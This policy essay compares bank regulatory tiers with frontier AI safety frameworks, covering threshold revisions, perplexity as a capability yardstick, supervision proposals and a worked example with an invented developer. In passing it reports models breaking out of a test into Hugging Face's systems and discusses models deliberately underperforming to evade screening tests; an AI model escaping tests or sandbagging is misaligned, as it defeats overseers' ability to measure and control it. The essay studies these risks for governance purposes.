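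Everyone can agree that a bank with $99 billion in assets is below a $100 billion threshold. But when the estimate for an AI model ranges from 1.3 to 3 and the threshold falls within that range, the tier depends on how the company treats the uncertainty. If a model counts as below the threshold until someone proves otherwise, it may stay in the lighter tier long after it has crossed the threshold.

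Readers cannot check METR's estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. This is a fairly serious reason for secrecy, but the redactions make the public depend on METR's judgment where the evidence is most ambiguous.

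### Rules that changed as models approached them

Companies have often revised their frameworks shortly before or after a rule became hard to satisfy:

| Date | Change | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six | It had just finished a round of tests three days late |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the thefts its security standard must prevent | It released its first models under that standard later the same month |
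| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | It was finding its research threshold hard to rule out |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons | It applied the threshold to Mythos 5.2 six months later |
| August 2026 | OpenAI was rewriting its framework | Its Astra model was nearing the Critical cybersecurity threshold |

Anthropic said the longer intervals would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests, the security change was minor, and the new weapons threshold better matched the danger that worried the company. Each reason is plausible. Companies wrote the early thresholds with little experience of the models they would apply to, and a framework that nobody could correct would soon be useless. Some revisions, such as the trust's new powers and more channels for employees to report violations, also made oversight stricter.

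The February change matters most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before adequate safeguards were ready. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the company for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop on its own. He also objected to Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework," which contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

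Flexibility is useful when a threshold turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop, which only matters when stopping would hurt the company. If one company paused alone, a less careful competitor could also take the lead. OpenAI's framework addresses this by letting the company adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

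OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a company will sometimes put its own model in the strictest tier. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, the first at that level. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

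The decision took 25 days, whereas SVB would have had its first stress test about three years after crossing its threshold. But the duties of the top tier were not ready. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 framework, had warned that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new security and monitoring for models in development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the monitoring at about 20%.

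OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be candid, because its models had recently broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Accounts differ on who was doing the internal checking at the time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

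### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Each company sets its own thresholds, so a "Critical" model at OpenAI has no exact equivalent at Anthropic. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Altman and Brockman did not specify the exact threshold.

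To judge when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each word or fragment that actually came next. If the model gives the right fragment a probability of 25% every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50%, its perplexity is 2, and a lower perplexity is better.

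The measure's advantages are that it is a single number, changes gradually and is easy to calculate. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold does not.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

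Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A developer close to a perplexity limit could stop improving its model's predictions and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. This would be worrying, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing reinforcement learning earlier in the year to improve safety, as Cotra notes.

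A developer could also make a model look weaker by leaving text similar to the test text out of the training data, since perplexity depends on the test text. These objections are strongest when perplexity is the only measure. OpenAI proposed it as one of several, but has not explained what would happen if the measures gave conflicting results.

### Developers behind the leading group

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's February rewrite, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Besides the three leaders (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), they are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Outsiders know much less about how most of these companies apply their frameworks, although Meta joined the three leaders in a pilot assessment reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

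No Chinese company is on the list. It omits DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, which are among the main developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu and the French developer Mistral both promised to publish a framework, but Mistral is missing too. Some of these companies may test for dangerous abilities privately or have published a policy since the list was made.

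The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading public models. They are further behind the strongest models overall, because the leading companies use some unreleased models internally.

If open-weight models were six months behind the leading companies' models, then by around March 2027 one could match the hacking ability that OpenAI classed as Critical. Most of the safeguards in those companies' frameworks would then be of little use, because filters and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, and anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without them.

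## Proposed designs for AI tiers, tested against the evidence

Most proposals for overseeing frontier AI would give outsiders more say over a developer's tier. They differ on who those outsiders should be, what they should measure and how much testing they could demand.

### The main proposals

Wills proposes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts government supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff. At first they would mostly collect reports and spread good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license.

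This design would let officials learn about the technology before they write detailed rules for it. But examiners would have few rules to enforce and would have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as Tarullo said of banks that are exempt from numerical liquidity rules. Wills concedes that officials may use this discretion arbitrarily, that developers can offer them much higher salaries, and that hackers may target the secrets they collect.

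Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* would limit supervision to cases where no other approach can work, the goal justifies giving officials broad discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The last condition is the least certain for AI. Supervision made banks safer, but bank examiners already knew how to recognize a bad loan.

A more intensive design gives each leading developer its own supervisory team, which follows the company all year. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important US banks. Advocates argue that AI developers need similar teams because the worst risks may arise during development, when a company uses its newest model for its own research, and visits timed to product releases would miss them. The team wouldn't need to work from the company's offices, since British bank supervisors mostly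 work from elsewhere.

Dedicated teams are practical only while there are few frontier developers. At 20 people per company, five companies would require 100 staff and 40 would require 800. A team that spends years with one company may also come to share its outlook, and rotating staff to prevent this would lose some of the knowledge that makes the team useful. The bank studies support extra attention at mid-sized banks but could not test it at the largest ones, which are the usual model for this proposal.

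In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would fix the main weakness of METR's reviews, which is that METR can only publish its findings. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The plan could still be sound, but Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, so legislators should check the details.

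Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts international bank capital rules to the models that developers use internally. A riskier model would need a larger safety "buffer", such as stricter network isolation, more independent audits or slower deployment. One of the measures that set the buffer estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

Effective compute at risk = C × A × R

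C is the model's effective training compute, A is how autonomously it can act, and R is how many users and other systems it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous system so far for A and the most widely deployed for R. The buffer also depends on how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and how many hours experts have spent testing it. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with access only to its answers.

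Mehta would put the most important companies in a top tier of their own, tighten requirements when the industry's abilities rise quickly, and relax them when progress slows. Banks have good reason to run down capital in bad times, because it is there to absorb losses, but slower progress in AI doesn't make a model that can help someone build a weapon any safer. The formula has a similar flaw. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, every other model's A is halved and its measured risk falls, even though its abilities haven't changed.

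Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent of a bank's auditable accounts or of a central bank that can contain a failure, and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. The measures could therefore give false assurance. They are still a design for a voluntary pilot and have no results yet.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines how much testing a regulator can justify. Under EU law, a regulator can require a test only if it provides useful information about the risk, no easier test would work equally well, and its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The paper suggests starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

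In one simple hacking test, for example, testers show the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find real flaws by itself, so only models that pass need a more realistic test. Screening models this way saves a lot of effort, but a model that deliberately underperforms would fail the first test and avoid the rest. Regulators could reduce this danger by giving the full tests to a random sample of the models that fail. Mougan and colleagues also admit that nobody has a settled method for comparing how much different tests reveal.

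### What to measure

A tier based on one proxy will miss some dangerous developers. Regulators can combine several measures, but the method they choose affects which models rank as riskiest. Suppose a frontier model has C = 2 × 10^26 and A = 0.9, but its developer keeps it isolated, so R = 0.01. A weaker public chatbot has C = 3 × 10^25, A = 0.3 and R = 0.8. Mehta's formula multiplies these values, giving the frontier model a score of 1.8 × 10^24 and the chatbot 7.2 × 10^24, or four times the risk. Yet if thieves copied the frontier model, its reach could expand within hours. Mehta would set a minimum value for R to prevent such results, but the ranking would then depend heavily on that minimum.

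A safer design moves a developer up a tier when any one measure is high, as the US bank categories do. A low compute threshold could serve as a first filter, and capability tests, research spending or number of users could each place a developer in the top tier. This would cover more developers that are harmless and give companies more figures to dispute. The evidence for this design is moderate. Under the old rules, SVB's foreign business would have brought it under stricter requirements that its size alone would not have triggered, but that was partly luck.

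### Who assigns the tier and how a firm appeals

The evidence against relying on self-classification is fairly strong, because banks with the most to gain reported the lowest risks. It would be better for developers to report the figures and for officials to check them and assign the tier. The evidence that officials would assign tiers accurately is weaker, since the FSA put Northern Rock in its lightest regime. Officials would also need staff who can rerun a developer's tests.

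Appeals matter more when officials assign the tiers, because officials can make mistakes or abuse their power. A government could threaten to put a developer in the top tier for refusing an unrelated demand. To guard against this, Mehta proposes judicial review of tier assignments, limits on how officials can use the data they collect, and expiry dates that end the system unless legislators renew it.

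Developers should stay in the higher tier while they appeal, as they do under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Otherwise a company could avoid oversight for years by going to court. A wrongly classified developer would have to comply in the meantime, so the agency should have to decide quickly, perhaps within 60 days. There is little evidence for any particular appeal system. MetLife's case shows that litigation can be slow and that an agency needs to follow its own written criteria, but it is only one case.

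### What triggers early promotion

Fast growth is the best-supported warning sign, but it also produces many false alarms. It should therefore trigger an examination, and the examiners can then decide whether to move the firm to a higher tier.

A sudden jump in a model's abilities justifies faster action. Mehta would use recent averages to set the normal requirements but, to avoid the delay that averaging causes, would tighten controls immediately if a model passed a danger level the agency had announced in advance. The logic is strong, but it depends on tests that are still unreliable, and a developer might avoid a test that could cost it months of sales. The agency therefore needs the power to run the test itself.

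Incidents are the hardest trigger to design. An agent's escape from a test provides evidence that no forecast can, but the agent may already have done harm. If reporting an incident automatically moves a developer into a stricter tier, staff will have a reason not to report it. The agency could examine the developer after any serious incident, and automatically move it to a stricter tier only if it hid the incident. There is little direct evidence on how well this would work.

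### How long the transition lasts

Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first Federal Reserve stress test, and AI abilities can change much faster than a bank's balance sheet. Mehta would measure AI risk over weeks to a few quarters, and Amodei proposes a wait of two to three months. Both time frames are educated guesses. The banking evidence supports short transitions but doesn't show how short they should be.

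The transition period could differ by duty. A developer knows its planned training compute in advance, so it can prepare its security and give examiners access before training starts. A full outside review takes longer, and rushing it could produce a worthless report. Short deadlines are harder on a company with 50 employees than on one with 5,000, so regulators could help smaller developers set up their reporting systems instead of giving them more time.

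### What checks the lowest tier keeps

The minimum for the lowest tier could be a short registration, a duty to report serious incidents, and random inspections using cheap tests like those Mougan and colleagues describe.

Random inspections are better at measuring a problem than at catching a particular developer. Suppose the lowest tier has 200 developers, five of them in the wrong tier, and the agency inspects 20 at random each year. Each year it has a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five, but only a 10% chance of finding any particular one. After several years the agency would have a rough idea of how many developers were in the wrong tier, but it would still need growth triggers and tips to find the most dangerous ones.

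The evidence for these checks is modest but consistent. British and Irish inspectors said visits were one of their main ways to notice changes in risk, and New York City learned almost nothing about employers that posted no audit. The main drawback is that harmless small developers must spend time on inspections, so an agency should keep most visits short.

### How to update thresholds: the Federal Reserve's plan

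In January, Bowman proposed in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (2026) that regulators tie thresholds to nominal GDP, which rises with both inflation and economic growth. According to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报, Reuters reported in September that the Federal Reserve was considering raising its top size threshold from $700 billion to about $960 billion, and its lower one from $100 billion to about $150 billion for some duties.

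A 37% increase would raise the $100 billion threshold to only $137 billion. The 42% increase estimated in Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* would raise it to about $142 billion. The $150 billion figure therefore seems to involve generous rounding or some relief beyond indexing. Risk.net calculated that the 42% increase would move five banks out of Category III.

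Banks argue that the 2019 thresholds now subject them to stricter rules than their risk warrants. They say that thresholds distort their business decisions, and the clustering of banks just below the thresholds supports this. They also put the cost of crossing $100 billion in assets at up to tens of millions of dollars a year. That figure deserves more skepticism, because banks' earlier estimates were several times higher than their behavior implied. Supporters of raising the thresholds expect more mergers among mid-sized banks, which could then compete better with the largest banks. 证券时报 reports that banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in ten years.

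Critics of bank mergers reply that consolidation would reduce competition and create banks whose failures do more damage. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a separate plan to raise one of its thresholds from $50 billion to $700 billion. Opponents have similarly called that plan an overreaction that endangers the entire banking system, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC’s Bank Threshold Change Puts System at Risk, Critics Warn* (2026).

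The 2023 failures strengthen the critics' case, because Signature would have been far below a $150 billion threshold. Indexing keeps a threshold about as strict as it was when regulators set it, so it can't correct one that was too high from the start. Unless the Federal Reserve also follows Bowman's suggestion to look beyond assets, a $140 billion bank with deposits as unstable as SVB's would get the same relief as a much safer bank of the same size.

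The choice of index also affects how fast a threshold rises. A March statement from the Federal Reserve (2026) described one capital proposal that used a three-year average of nominal GDP and others that used consumer prices. With 2% inflation and 2% real growth, a $100 billion threshold would rise in five years to $110 billion if it followed prices and to $122 billion if it followed nominal GDP. GDP is the better choice if the aim is to track a bank's size relative to the economy.

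Bowman told Congress in June that she hoped to make a proposal soon (Bautzer, 2026, *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*). In October she said the Board would consider new thresholds later in the year, with automatic updates every five years (杨, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*). On December 1, EconoTimes reported that the Federal Reserve was still developing its proposal. The Fed can change the $700 billion threshold and the liquidity, reporting and capital planning duties it added at $100 billion. Only Congress can change some of the others, and a House bill would index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, according to Banking Dive.

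### Why indexing doesn't work for compute

Indexing makes sense for banks because a bank with $100 billion in assets matters less in a larger economy. But some AI dangers don't shrink this way. A model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous after other models overtake it.

A fixed compute threshold can also become too low and too high at the same time. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, a training run of that size costs $140 million today, the price of computing halves in two years, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability by two thirds each year. In two years the same run will cost $70 million, so companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford it and will face duties meant for the leaders. But a developer will need only about 10^25 operations to match today's 10^26 model, so it could build an equally dangerous model well below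 the threshold.

Moving the compute threshold can't solve both problems, because a higher one would miss more dangerous models and a lower one would burden more harmless developers. Regulators could instead keep a low threshold for registration and cheap tests, and base the expensive duties mainly on what a model can do. An agency that can change its thresholds without new legislation could respond faster, but companies would also lobby it more often.

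Mehta suggests that thresholds that move would be harder for developers to game. But banks that were unsure where a boundary would fall shrank further to stay safely below it. The case for updating thresholds is strong, but nobody has yet shown which method of updating them works best for AI.

### An invented developer under two systems

Suppose a start-up called Larch goes from obscurity to near the frontier in one year. Under the first system, stricter duties begin 18 months after a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody checks smaller developers.

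The second system uses the same threshold but a 90-day transition. Developers register every model above 10^24 operations. The agency examines any developer whose compute or user numbers triple within six months and inspects 10% of the others at random each year. If a model exceeds a danger level in testing, its developer must add security and misuse filters immediately and meet the other duties within 90 days.

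| Month | What Larch does | Fixed threshold, long transition | Growth triggers and random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations | No checks | Larch registers the model |
| April | Trains a model with 2 × 10^25 | No checks | Examiners visit because compute has grown fivefold; the model fails a cheap hacking test |
| July | Trains a model with 6 × 10^25 that can find serious software flaws | No checks | The model passes the cheap test, so examiners start longer ones |
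| August | Sells the July model | No checks | The longer tests confirm the danger; Larch must add safeguards before it continues selling |
| November | Prepares its next model | No checks | The remaining duties take effect |
| December | Trains a near-frontier model with 1.5 × 10^26 | Larch crosses the threshold; duties begin 18 months later | Larch is already in the higher tier |

Under the first system, Larch's duties begin 23 months after it trains the dangerous model. By then it may have replaced that model several times. Under the second, the first safeguards take effect after about a month. Even if the tests missed the danger, Larch would face the full duties in March of the second year, 15 months earlier than under the first system.

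The second system costs more. If 30 of 200 smaller developers set off the growth trigger in a year and the agency inspects another 17 at random, the 47 visits, at 100 hours each, will require almost three full-time examiners. On many of these visits, the examiners will find nothing. Larch also loses some sales while it adds safeguards, and the result depends on examiners who can run difficult tests within weeks.

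Random checks probably made no difference to Larch, because it set off the growth trigger first. They would have mattered more if Larch had distilled a stronger company's model with only 4 × 10^24 operations and kept its user numbers steady. Its growth would not have attracted attention, and the agency would have had only a 10% chance of inspecting it that year. The agency would probably have learned of the danger from an employee, a customer or an incident.
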